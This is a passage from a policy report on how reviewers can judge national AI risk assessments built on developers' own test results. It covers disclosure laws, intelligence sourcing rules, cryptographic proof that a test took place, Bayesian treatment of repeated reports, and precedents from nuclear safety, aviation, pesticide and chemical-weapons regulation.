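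The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with extra questions for developers of the most advanced models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, sets the rules for the Commission's own tests. It keeps the April draft's employee-level access and lets the Commission have the company switch off any logging that would track the testers. Outside experts must declare any interests, and the Commission must consider their contracts with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. If the Commission published the results of such a test, a reviewer would have most of what a grade 5 entry needs.

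An international reviewer would see very little of this material. The public gets only a summary of a model report, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The AI Office gets the unredacted report unless a national security law that applies to the developer requires redactions. That exception could matter a great deal for American companies' weapons tests. Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets and security interests. It lets them share confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have signed a confidentiality arrangement, but has no similar provision for experts appointed by an international body.

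Even the EU's own scientific panel gets limited access. *Article 17 Conditions for granting access to the received documentation or information* allows only the member leading the work and the contributors to see documents the Commission has requested for the panel, and only for a limited time. Article 78 requires authorities to delete the data they collect once they no longer need it. Signatories, however, have to keep their documentation for at least ten years, so a reviewer who arrives two years later may find that only the developer still has the evidence.

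California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Under section 22757.12 of the state's Business and Professions Code, a large developer that releases a new leading model must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". It doesn't have to name the evaluators, so it could probably comply by writing that two outside organisations had tested the model. If the developer redacts anything, it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full text for five years.

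SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith. A claim repeated from a Californian system card therefore carries slightly more weight, because the company could face a penalty for inventing it. But the law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. According to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), it covers help with weapons only if that help is "expert-level" and could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, but these are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law.

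New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, with changes that brought it closer to California's law, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's summary. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that developers must publish a transparency report before or when they release a new or substantially changed leading model. Companies that only build products on someone else's model are exempt. A system card can serve as the report, as in California.

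New York's legislators removed two provisions that would have helped reviewers trace which claims were independently checked. The original bill would have given the state's attorney general the unredacted safety protocols, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final law instead sends reports to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. MultiState also notes that the final law omits the outside audits that earlier drafts required.

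| | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Voluntary way to comply with a binding law | In force | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| What the public sees | Summary of the model report, where necessary | Summaries of risk assessments and results | Transparency report |
| Outside testers | Required, with exceptions | Developer reports how far they were involved | No audit required |
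| What officials see | Full model report | Also confidential summaries on internal use | Reports to the new office |
| Route for an international reviewer to confidential material | None; foreign regulators need an agreement | None in the text | None known |

A European official may therefore know who tested a model but be unable to share the documents. But the tester's name, the date and the version number in the source table rarely help a competitor or an attacker, so governments could ask developers to agree in advance to the release of those entries.

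### Sourcing rules from intelligence analysis

Intelligence agencies have long had to write findings for readers who can't see the evidence. In 2002, American analysts concluded that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons. They relied largely on one informant, known as Curveball. German intelligence handled him, and the Americans could not question him directly. He later admitted making the story up. Congress ordered standards for analysis in 2004, and the Director of National Intelligence issued Intelligence Community Directives 203 and 206 three years later.

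Under the 2015 version of Directive 206, analysts cite the source of each significant piece of reporting, much as in a scholarly work, and describe what affects that source's quality. They can also summarize the strengths and weaknesses of the whole source base and identify the sources that matter most to the conclusions. For claim 7 in Norland's table, the source description might read: "Company X's system card, March 2026. The company built and sells the model, ran the trial itself and has not shared the transcripts."

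Directive 203, which sets the wider standards, requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, including their access, motives and possible bias. Analysts must also distinguish between what a source reported, what they assumed and what they concluded. Norland's sentence on biology would become three: "Company X reported that novices with X-2 were 1.5 times as likely to grow a yeast culture. We assume that growing yeast is a fair stand-in for growing a pathogen. We judge that X-2 gives novices moderate uplift." A biologist could then challenge the assumption without disputing the company's figure.

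The directive also tells analysts to explain how their judgement would change if an important assumption proved wrong. It sets fixed ranges for words that express probability, such as 55 to 80% for "likely". Analysts shouldn't put this probability in the same sentence as their confidence in the evidence, because readers confuse the two.

These rules require little beyond the analysts' time, and a ministry could adopt them without access to a model. But following them can't establish that a source told the truth, and the sourcing often stays secret. The public version of the American assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 election gave the same conclusions as the classified one, without the full supporting information. An international reviewer would need at least the source descriptions, even if the public did not get them.

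### Proving that a test took place

A source table depends on people filling it in truthfully. Signed logs, secure hardware and zero-knowledge proofs can prove parts of a row.

A signed log makes it hard to change a test record afterwards. The developer computes a fingerprint of the model, a short string that changes completely if anyone alters a single number in the file. As the test runs, the software records every question, answer and setting, and adds to each entry the fingerprint of the one before. If someone deleted a bad answer, the fingerprint in the next entry would no longer match the entry before it. At the end, the developer signs the last entry with a digital key and deposits the signed entry with an outside body, which records the time. A reviewer with the log can later recompute the fingerprints and check them against the recorded ones.

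Signed logs take little computing time to produce. A processor that reads a gigabyte a second could fingerprint a one-terabyte model in about 17 minutes. But the developer could write false entries from the start, or run the test ten times and deposit only the log with the result it prefers. To prevent that selective reporting, the developer would have to register every run before starting it, and someone would have to watch for unregistered runs.

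Secure hardware makes false entries harder to create, because the chip signs a record of the test. The developer and the government first agree on the test program. The developer then loads its model, and the government its questions, in encrypted form into a sealed part of the machine that neither side can read. The chip computes digital fingerprints of the program, the model and the questions, runs the test, and signs a statement that links the fingerprints to the score. The reviewer checks this signature against the chip maker's public key. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes this method and a prototype tested on Llama 3.1, one of Meta's downloadable models.

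The extra computing time can be small. In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) found that the secure mode on Nvidia's H100 chips slowed typical requests to a language model by less than 7%, and that the slowdown was close to zero for larger models and longer texts.

The main weakness is physical access. In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to read the memory traffic of such machines and forge their signed statements. The attacker needs access to the hardware, which a developer that owns the machine already has. A government that distrusts the developer should therefore want the machine kept in a neutral building or under seal.

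A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust a chip. The developer publishes a commitment to the model's weights, which keeps the weights secret but prevents the developer from swapping them for others. It then runs the model on a question, converts the calculation into a long series of equations, and uses these to produce a short proof that the committed weights give the stated answer. The reviewer can check the proof without learning the weights.

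Zero-knowledge proofs take a lot of computation to produce. In *zkLLM*, Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) needed just under 15 minutes on one graphics processor to prove a single run of a model with 13 billion weights. The proof was under 200 kilobytes and took seconds to check. At 15 minutes per answer, a set of 280 questions would take 70 hours, which is tolerable. But each run covered only about 2,000 tokens, and Anthropic's RNA design test allowed one million. Even if the work grew only in proportion to length, proving one attempt of that length would take about five days, and the leading models are probably far larger. Newer methods and more processors would shorten this, but in the near future zero-knowledge proofs will suit short question sets better than long tasks.

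All three methods also cannot show that the tested model is the one being sold, unless the developer attaches the same kind of signature or proof to the answers customers receive.

None of the methods shows that the test was good. For example, a proof of OpenAI's virology scores for o3 and o1 would have certified a result that hid a real improvement. The methods also can't cover a whole uplift trial. A chip can sign every answer the model gave the beginners in the yeast trial, but it can't confirm that the company recruited real beginners, that the comparison group had no access to the model, or that anything grew in the dish.

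## If thirty states report the same developer result, how much evidence is that?

If thirty states repeat one developer's result without checking it, a reviewer has the evidence of only one test. Any mistake in that test is a shared error, meaning that it carries over into all thirty reports. Real cases will often be less clear-cut because some states will have checked part of the result. The reviewer can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, to calculate how much each kind of report adds.

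### One test, repeated or checked

The figures in this example are invented. Before seeing any test results, a reviewer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model gives serious uplift. The developer's test returns "no serious uplift" 95% of the time when there is none and 30% of the time when there is.

Of 1,000 such models, 200 would give serious uplift, and 60 of those would pass the test anyway. Of the other 800, 760 would pass. So 820 models would pass, and 60 of them, or 7.3%, would be dangerous. Bayes' rule gives the same answer: (0.20 × 0.30) / (0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.95) = 0.06 / 0.82. One clean result therefore lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 20% to 7.3%.

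Now a state also reports that the model is clean. The effect depends on what the state did.

| What the state did | Dangerous models that get both clean reports | Other models that get both clean reports | Chance of serious uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restated the developer's result | 60 × 1 = 60 | 760 × 1 = 760 | 60 / 820 = 7.3% |
| Ran a check that copies the developer's outcome half the time | 60 × 0.65 = 39 | 760 × 0.975 = 741 | 39 / 780 = 5.0% |
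| Ran a fully independent check with the same error rates | 60 × 0.30 = 18 | 760 × 0.95 = 722 | 18 / 740 = 2.4% |

In the middle row, half the checks repeat the clean result automatically and the other half are real tests. A dangerous model therefore passes with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.65, and any other model with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.975.

A state that restates the developer's result adds no evidence, because it would have written the same sentence whether or not the developer was right. Goldman (2001) proved this in general in *Experts*, using the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The same holds when a state repeats only some results. If it repeats 80% of clean results, and does so equally often for dangerous and harmless models, the chance that the model is dangerous is still 7.3%.

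If the developer's test had found serious uplift, the chance would have risen to 140 / 180, or 78%, and thirty states repeating that finding would not have raised it further.

Repeating the result thirty times also can't show whether the assumed error rates are right. If the test misses 60% of dangerous models, a clean result lowers the chance that the model is dangerous only to 13.6%. A different test might reveal the higher miss rate.

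### The effective number of reports

Many sets of reports lie somewhere between pure copying and full independence. A standard formula estimates how many independent reports they are worth:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of reports and ρ (rho) is the correlation between their errors. A ρ of 0 means that a mistake in one report doesn't help predict a mistake in another, while a ρ of 1 means that the reports are always wrong together. For thirty reports with a correlation of 0.9, the effective number is 30 / (1 + 29 × 0.9) = 30 / 27.1, or about 1.1.

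In the invented example, a correlation of 0.9 means that when the developer's test misses a dangerous model, the state's report also misses it 93% of the time, compared with 30% for an independent check. The check that copies the developer's result half the time has a correlation of 0.5.

The formula comes from the variance of an average. If thirty people measure a table and their errors are independent, the errors partly cancel, and the variance of the average is a thirtieth of the variance of one measurement. If they all use the same misprinted tape measure, averaging more measurements doesn't reduce the error from the tape. When every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance of the average is (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n times that of a single measurement, and the effective number of measurements is the inverse of that fraction.

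| Correlation between errors (ρ) | Effective number, 5 reports | Effective number, 30 reports | Limit, however many reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 30 | None |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 7.7 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.09 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

However many states report the result, their reports are equivalent to at most 1/ρ independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between the reports' errors. With even a modest correlation, most of the later reports add almost no evidence. Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

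Errors can be correlated even if nobody copies anybody. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine AI models from seven model families on judging how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected from nine independent judges of the same accuracy.

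States that run their own tests could have the same problem if they all use similar methods. If thirty states had re-run OpenAI's easier version of the virology test, which did not show o3's improvement over o1, they would probably all have missed it too. Their agreement would have ruled out a scoring mistake by OpenAI, but a single state using SecureBio's harder version would have learned more about the models.

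Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found something similar with AI judges. On one set of questions, six leading models together provided only as much evidence as 1.9 independent judges. Adding five weaker models, which tended to make different mistakes, raised the figure to 3.8. These numbers don't apply to national testers, which aren't language models, but the results are a reason to value a new method more than a repeat of an old one.

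The formula is limited because it gives every report equal weight. Suppose 27 of the thirty states restate the developer's result and three run their own independent tests. The average correlation across all pairs is about 0.81, and the formula gives an effective number of 1.2. But a reviewer with a source table can count four separate tests, the developer's and three by states. If all four were clean, the chance of serious uplift falls to about 0.25%. The formula is therefore most useful when a reviewer knows that the reports overlap but can't tell which states copied.

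### What happens when a reviewer counts states

A reviewer who mistakes five restatements of one result for five independent tests would put the chance of serious uplift at about 1 in 1,300, when the right figure is still 7.3%, or about 1 in 14. With thirty restatements, the mistaken figure is about one in four quadrillion. Few reviewers would do this calculation, but reading that thirty states agree has much the same effect, and the reader will see little reason to pay for another test.

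Counting states is most misleading when one of them disagrees. Suppose 29 states restate the developer's clean result, and the thirtieth runs an independent test and finds serious uplift. Only two tests were run, and they disagree, even though a count of states would favor the clean result 29 to 1. Of the 60 dangerous models that passed the developer's test, the state's test would catch 42. It would also wrongly flag 38 of the 760 other models that passed. Of the 80 models flagged, 42 would be dangerous, so the chance of serious uplift is 52.5%.

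### How citations built a medical belief

In one well-documented case from medical research, repetition outweighed contrary evidence. Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced the belief that beta amyloid, a protein associated with Alzheimer's disease, also builds up in and damages the muscles of people with inclusion body myositis. He found 242 papers that discussed the belief and 675 citations between them.

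Very few of those papers contained relevant patient data. Four widely cited ones supported the belief, but all four came from the same laboratory, and two probably reported mostly the same data. Six other papers weakened or contradicted the belief. In three of these, independent laboratories examined a total of 35 patients. They found no affected muscle fibres in 28 patients and at most five in each of the others, although a typical sample contains thousands of fibres.

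The four supporting papers received 94% of the citations to this evidence, and the six critical ones received 6%. Other researchers mostly ignored the critical papers, which nobody had refuted, while the number of supporting citations grew sevenfold between 1996 and 2007. Greenberg also traced the chains of citations from paper to paper and found that 63% ran through a single review article and 95% ran through four reviews by the same research group. The reviews contained no new data on the question.

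Some claims also became firmer as researchers repeated them. One paper suggested that the protein deposits "may represent" early changes in the disease, and a later paper, citing the first, stated as fact that the deposits came first. By contrast, later reports kept the caution in Anthropic's warning about Claude Opus 4.

Greenberg studied how the belief spread and did not test whether it was true. But a reader who counted papers in 2007 would have thought the evidence overwhelming, even though the main support came from one laboratory and several others had failed to find the effect. Reviewers who counted national assessments could make the same mistake, particularly if most of the assessments cited the same international report.

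### Circular reporting

Intelligence analysts call a related problem circular reporting, in which information from one source reaches a reader by several routes and so appears to be independently confirmed. With AI, an international report might cite a developer's findings, a ministry might cite the report, and the developer might then cite the ministry as evidence that governments agree with those findings.

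The false story of Iraq's mobile weapons laboratories is a simpler case of the same problem. Between January 2000 and September 2001, a US military intelligence service sent out almost 100 reports from the informant Curveball. According to the *Case Study* by the WMD Commission, a US presidential inquiry, the service did not try to check him because it saw itself as a "conduit". If their correlation is 1, a hundred reports count as only one independent report. The commission also found that the president's daily briefings could make repeated reports from one source look like confirmation.

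American analysts thought they had corroboration from three other informants, who had each supplied one report. One later recanted. Another had been exposed as a fabricator months before the main intelligence estimate of October 2002, but the military service had never recalled his report, and analysts used it again.

Another part of the case against Iraq relied on forged documents about a uranium purchase from Niger. The International Atomic Energy Agency examined them with outside experts and told the UN Security Council that they were "not authentic", as the Carnegie Endowment (2004) recounts. An analyst at the US State Department had already warned of problems with the documents. Two larger American agencies also had copies but didn't examine them carefully and continued to publish the claim, according to *Niger Conclusions*, part of a 2004 Senate committee report. The committee found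 that neither had since published a correction outside the agency.

If a developer withdraws a result that thirty states have repeated, each government has to notice and amend its own assessment. Until they do, a reviewer will keep finding agreement on a result the developer no longer supports.

### When a restatement does carry information

A state's decision to repeat a developer's result is evidence if the state would have been more likely to object to a false result than to a true one. It might have secret intelligence that contradicts the developer. Suppose a state would object to 20% of the clean results for dangerous models and 2% of those for other models. If it repeats the result without objecting, the chance of serious uplift falls slightly, from 7.3% to 48 / 792.8, or 6.1%. If the state would object equally often in both cases, the chance stays at 7.3%.

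Goldman accepts this kind of exception. A second opinion counts if the person reached it by a separate route, or checked the first expert's reasons and found no faults. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, goes further and denies that the principle behind Goldman's argument holds in general. The objection deserves to be taken seriously partly because followers may choose whom to follow. If a ministry repeats results only from developers whose earlier claims have held up, its choice is some evidence of the developer's reliability. But thirty ministries that chose a developer because of the same reputation would add little more evidence than one.

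Officials will usually say that they would have objected to a bad result, so a reviewer needs better evidence than their word. The reviewer can start by asking which developer claims the state left out, qualified or queried, and asking to see the correspondence from the time. If a ministry has repeated every claim in every system card it received, it probably doesn't filter the claims.

Shared errors also suggest copying. Independent testers are unlikely to make the same odd mistake, though they may well agree on a correct figure. If several national assessments contained the wrong model name that Anthropic corrected in its June 2026 card, the officials had almost certainly copied it from Anthropic or from one another without noticing the error.

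A reviewer could also test the officials directly by giving them developers' claims with the company names removed and a serious fault added to some, such as a danger threshold that no score could reach. If the officials accept the faulty claims as often as the sound ones, the reviewer should treat their agreement with a developer as no evidence beyond the developer's own test.

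## How have other international reviews handled national reports built on company data?

Governments have long written safety reports from data that companies gave them, and other governments have had to decide how much to trust those reports. In well-documented cases from nuclear power, aviation, pesticides and chemical weapons, reviewers rarely repeated a company's tests. They learned most when they could check the government's report against something the company held, such as a plant, an engineering file or an application for approval.

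### The nuclear stress tests of 2011 and 2012

After the accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011, EU leaders asked for a safety review of every nuclear plant in the EU. The European Nuclear Safety Regulators Group (ENSREG), a body of national regulators, designed "stress tests" with the European Commission. The tests covered earthquakes, floods and extreme weather, the loss of power or cooling, and the handling of a severe accident. All 15 EU states with nuclear plants took part, as did Switzerland and Ukraine. The 17 countries together had more than 140 reactors.

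The operators assessed their own plants between June and October 2011, using a common specification, and proposed improvements. National regulators reviewed this work, set extra requirements where they saw a need, and sent in national reports by the end of December. From January to April 2012, more than 70 experts from 24 European countries reviewed the reports.

According to ENSREG's *Peer review report* (2012), at least three experts read each national report, and the reviewers sent more than 2,000 written questions, or about 120 per country. Regulators answered them in person during two weeks of meetings in Luxembourg. In March, teams of eight spent three or four days in each country and visited one plant of their choice. Nobody could review their own country. The national regulator could comment on the draft findings, but the team decided the final text.

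The visits were brief and narrow. In Germany the team chose the Grafenrheinfeld plant and looked at emergency preparedness and the availability of specific equipment. It did not evaluate the plant as a whole, according to the German Environment Ministry's *Review of European nuclear power plants to be continued*. The European Commission wrote that the visits were meant to strengthen the stress tests without encroaching on national inspectors' work. A team on such a visit can confirm that an emergency generator exists, but not recalculate the worst flood the plant might face.

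The reviewers found no sign that any plant was operating outside the terms of its licence, although they noted minor deviations from the rules. Their most useful finding was that very few national reports assessed "cliff-edge" effects in the way the specification asked. In a cliff-edge effect, a slightly larger event causes a much worse outcome, as when a flood rises just above the wall that protects the backup generators. Several countries argued that they didn't need to assess these effects for flooding, and the reviewers accepted this only where the local geography made such a flood practically impossible. The reviewers could easily see these gaps because all 17 countries had answered the same questions.

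Critics thought the reviewers were too close to the people they were reviewing. ENSREG itself recorded that participants in a public meeting in January 2012 questioned the independence of the process. In a longer critique commissioned by Greenpeace, *Critical Review of the EU Stress Test performed on Nuclear Power Plants*, Wenisch and Becker (2012) objected that the tests had no pass or fail criteria and that the people who carried out and vetted them were not impartial, according to an extract published by WISE, an anti-nuclear organisation.

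Both objections have some force, although Greenpeace campaigns against nuclear power and the critique called for phasing it out. Seven of the eight members of the board that ran the review were senior regulators, and the country under review had to confirm the members of the visiting team. Without a pass mark, reviewers can list a plant's weaknesses but can't say that it failed. Developers' reports on AI models have a similar gap when they leave out which result would have changed the conclusion.

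The public report also left out the conclusions of a separate group that examined how well the plants could resist an attack, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

The review led to further action. The reviewers recommended common European guidance on natural hazards, reassessing those hazards at least every ten years, and urgent work to protect the containment buildings that hold in radioactive material. According to NS Energy, ENSREG agreed an action plan in July 2012, review groups visited eight more plants, and states wrote national action plans for foreign experts to review the following April. But ENSREG called the review an exceptional exercise that countries could not repeat often, because it had taken so many people and so much money.

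### The Boeing 737 MAX

In March 2017 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX, the latest version of an airliner it had first certified in 1967. Two of the new aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor reading.

The FAA then asked foreign authorities to help examine its work. The Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR) had an independent chair and 28 members from the FAA, NASA and the aviation authorities of Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, Indonesia, Japan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. None of the panel members from the FAA had worked on certifying the aircraft. The FAA set the terms, which limited the review mainly to the flight control system and excluded when the aircraft should fly again.

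Boeing supplied most of the evidence for the certificate and employed many of the people who approved it. American law lets the FAA delegate certification work to qualified company employees, who check on its behalf whether a design meets the rules. Boeing's unit for this work had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that oversaw them had 45 staff, 24 of them engineers, for all of Boeing's airliner programmes. JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) states that the FAA at first delegated the acceptance of about 40% of the project's certification plans to Boeing, and delegated more as the work went on. The FAA initially retained the safety documents on MCAS but later delegated those too.

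The JATR team didn't object to delegation as such, which most aviation authorities practise. It was more concerned about how little the FAA knew about the system it was certifying. The team wrote that the FAA was "not completely unaware of MCAS", but that the information was in fragments and had gone to groups that were not in touch with one another. Four of its findings explain how this happened:

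- Many of the certification documents were revisions of those for the previous 737, so the description of MCAS was spread over several of them.
- Boeing first designed MCAS for high-speed manoeuvres and later extended it to low speeds. It didn't update the certification plans and some of the safety documents to describe the extension.
- The FAA received a summary of Boeing's hazard analysis, while the details and important assumptions stayed in Boeing's internal papers. Even the summary arrived too late to influence the design.
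- During certification, someone decided to remove MCAS from the draft manual for flight crews. As a result, the FAA board responsible for pilot training was not fully aware of the system and couldn't properly judge what pilots needed to learn.

An FAA official could therefore have read every document in good faith and still approved an earlier, milder version of MCAS than the one on the aircraft. A government that cites a system card runs the same risk if the developer released a different version of the model from the one it tested.

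The team also found that Boeing and the FAA shared an assumption about how quickly pilots react. FAA guidance for test flights often allowed one second for a pilot to recognise a fault and three more to react, and Boeing designed around those four seconds. MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, by 0.27 degrees per second, so the stabiliser would move only about 1.1 degrees in that time. The team found no studies supporting this decades-old guidance. A NASA study of working airline pilots had found much slower reactions, even to faults they were expecting. The FAA would therefore have found nothing wrong if it had checked Boeing's calculation against its own guidance.

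The reviewers had good access but little time. They met for four weeks in total and spent two of them reviewing compliance documents that Boeing held. They also flew Boeing's engineering simulator. They could not obtain the contents of the MCAS briefings that some FAA staff may have received, so they couldn't determine exactly how much those staff had been told. They also couldn't establish how experienced the FAA's engineers were. The team said that none of its members had the expertise to judge maintenance, and it offered no opinion on the subject.

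The reviewers nevertheless concluded that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to a safer design. They also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA. Those employees had to try to resolve difficulties within the company before taking them to the FAA's experts.

Congress changed the law in December 2020, and manufacturers now have to disclose safety-critical information about systems of this kind. The FAA still delegates certification work, but it now approves the company employees who act on its behalf, and supervisors who interfere with their work face penalties.

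Foreign authorities had based their approvals of the aircraft largely on the FAA's, so they shared the gaps in its knowledge. Once they could read Boeing's files, some of the same authorities found those gaps within months, but both crashes had already happened.

### Glyphosate and the copied assessment

Glyphosate is the active ingredient in Roundup, a weedkiller that Monsanto developed. When a pesticide's EU approval comes up for renewal, the manufacturers submit their own studies, a review of the published research and a summary of both. A member state uses these to draft an assessment, which the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) and the other member states review. In the renewal that began in the 2010s, Germany drafted the assessment, and the applicant was the Glyphosate Task Force, a group of manufacturers that included Monsanto.

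Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) assessed the health risks of glyphosate and declared in March 2015 that it was not carcinogenic. That month, the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified it as a probable human carcinogen. Journalists and politicians began to ask who had written the German assessment. The German agriculture ministry told parliament that the relevant chapters contained only assessments written by BfR staff.

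Nine members of the European Parliament later commissioned a study to measure how much of the German assessment had been copied from the manufacturers' application. Weber and Burtscher-Schaden (2019), in *Detailed Expert Report on Plagiarism and superordinated Copy Paste*, used software to find matching passages in the two documents. They then read those passages and separated copying the agency had acknowledged from copying it had presented as its own work, which they called plagiarism.

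| Part of the German assessment | Agency | Share of text copied | Share copied and presented as the agency's own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health risks: manufacturers' studies | BfR | 81.4% | 0% |
| Health risks: published studies | BfR | 72.8% | 50.1% |
| Environmental risks: published studies | German Environment Agency | 2.5% | 0.1% |

About 70% of the whole volume on health risks matched the application. The largest figure in the table is not the most troubling one, because the BfR disclosed the copying in the chapters on the manufacturers' studies. It said it was reproducing their summaries and added its own comments in italics, so readers could tell who had written what.

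The chapters on published studies had no such markings. The BfR copied the manufacturers' explanation of how they had reviewed the literature and placed it under a heading that described it as the German authority's approach. In the chapter on DNA damage, it left out the name of the scientist who had written the review for the manufacturers. Eberhard Greiser, an epidemiologist, had earlier accused the BfR of falsification because he disagreed with criticisms of certain studies and mistook the industry's opinion for an official judgement. An international reviewer could easily make the same mistake with a national AI assessment.

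Weber and Burtscher-Schaden also found 58 reliability ratings of individual published studies, all of which matched the manufacturers' ratings word for word. Even an assessor who agreed with the manufacturers 95% of the time would match all 58 only about once in 20 tries. The BfR therefore probably didn't rate the studies from scratch, although in some chapters, including the one on cancer, it added its own comments after the ratings.

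The BfR had answered earlier accusations of copying in September 2017. Its *Glyphosate assessment* (2017) argued that assessment authorities worldwide include passages from applicants' documents after reviewing them critically. The agency said it had examined all the original studies and deleted numerous passages that were false or scientifically unsound. It saw no reason to rewrite a manufacturer's summary of a study if the summary was correct. It added that the law makes manufacturers pay for the required tests and that the authorities do not run their own experiments. When the 2019 study appeared, the agency repeated that it reviews the originals of all reported studies and rejected "all accusations of deliberate deception", according to Seed World's *European Assessment Of Glyphosate Is Quality-Assured And Independent* (2019).

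The BfR has a point, because an official can read a long study of rats, agree with the manufacturer's summary and paste it into the assessment. Comparison software measures how much text two documents share, but not how much work an official did before copying it. Still, the agency could have avoided most of the dispute by marking the copied passages, as it did in the chapters on the manufacturers' studies.

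The study's figures are more dependable than its conclusions. Burtscher-Schaden works for Global 2000, an Austrian environmental group, and had already published a book critical of glyphosate's approval. But two outside experts on plagiarism checked samples of the comparison, and anyone can repeat it because the data are public. Weber and Burtscher-Schaden also suggest that the copying affected the verdict on cancer, which is harder to show. The BfR pointed out that authorities in the United States, Canada, Australia, Japan and elsewhere had also decided against classifying glyphosate as carcinogenic. It also said these authorities had access to the same original data, so their agreement reflects several readings of largely the same experiments. This makes it stronger evidence than a copied assessment, though weaker than new experiments would be.

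Authorities in other countries also copied from manufacturers. In 2018 the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk examined EU assessments of 25 other pesticide ingredients and found unattributed copying in 15 of them. According to Weber and Burtscher-Schaden, EFSA replied that its task was to "review the manufacturer's self-assessment and not to rewrite everything".

Since March 2021, a 2019 EU transparency law has required companies and laboratories to notify EFSA of studies commissioned to support an application, which makes it harder to hide an unwelcome result. EFSA publishes the studies it receives, apart from confidential parts, and the Commission can ask it to commission its own in exceptional cases. France, Hungary, the Netherlands and Sweden jointly drafted the assessment for glyphosate's next renewal, and the Commission renewed the approval for ten years in November 2023. Manufacturers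 still commission and pay for most of the tests.

### Laboratory fraud and Good Laboratory Practice

Publishing a study is of limited use if the laboratory invented the data. In the 1970s, American officials discovered that Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, an Illinois company that tested drugs and pesticides for manufacturers, had fabricated results. Governments had approved products based on its work. In 1983 a jury convicted three of the company's former officials of fraud.

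The US Food and Drug Administration responded in 1978 with rules called Good Laboratory Practice, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted its own version in 1981. Before each study, a laboratory has to write a plan and name one person responsible for the study. Staff not involved in the study check the work. The laboratory keeps the raw data, and government inspectors visit to see whether they can trace the figures in a finished report back to those data.

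Good Laboratory Practice rules make it harder to invent or lose data, but a laboratory can follow every rule and still design a study badly, for example by using too few rats. The rules can also distort how officials weigh evidence. The German glyphosate assessment used a rating scale that gave the top score only to studies that followed them. University laboratories usually don't work under these rules, so in practice only the manufacturers' studies could earn that score.

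In the same year, the OECD's members agreed on the mutual acceptance of data. If a laboratory in one member country tests a chemical using the OECD's standard methods and Good Laboratory Practice, the other members must accept the data for their own safety assessments, though they can still draw different conclusions from it. This spares companies from repeating the same animal tests in every country. Drug companies benefit in a similar way when medicines regulators rely on one another's inspections.

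The OECD evaluates national inspection programmes roughly once every ten years, because countries that accept foreign data have to trust foreign inspectors. Inspectors from other countries accompany the national inspectors to a laboratory and watch them work. The visitors judge whether the state can catch a bad study, which lets other governments put some trust in results that no foreigner has examined. Countries outside the OECD can join the arrangement, but must pass an evaluation before members are obliged to accept their data.

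### Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention has the most developed system for turning company data into national reports that outsiders can check. Its 193 member states declare chemical plants that could contribute to weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects some of those plants.

Each year a small British government office collects information from about 350 companies, universities and other organisations, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). The law requires them to respond and to admit international inspectors. The office combines the responses into national declarations and sends them to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). In 2025 the OPCW made five inspections in Britain,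 three at industrial plants and two at a defence laboratory.

The number of inspections depends on how dangerous the chemicals are. The table uses figures for 2024 from OPCW (2025). The last column shows how long inspectors would take to inspect every plant of each type at that year's pace.

| Type of plant | Plants open to inspection | Inspections in 2024 | Years to cover them all |
|---|---|---|---|
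| Schedule 1: nerve agents and other chemicals with very few peaceful uses | 28 | 11 | 2.5 |
| Schedule 2: chemicals under less strict controls | 229 | 42 | 5.5 |
| Schedule 3: chemicals that industry often makes in large quantities | 374 | 10 | 37 |
| Other plants that make organic chemicals | 4,441 | 137 | 32 |
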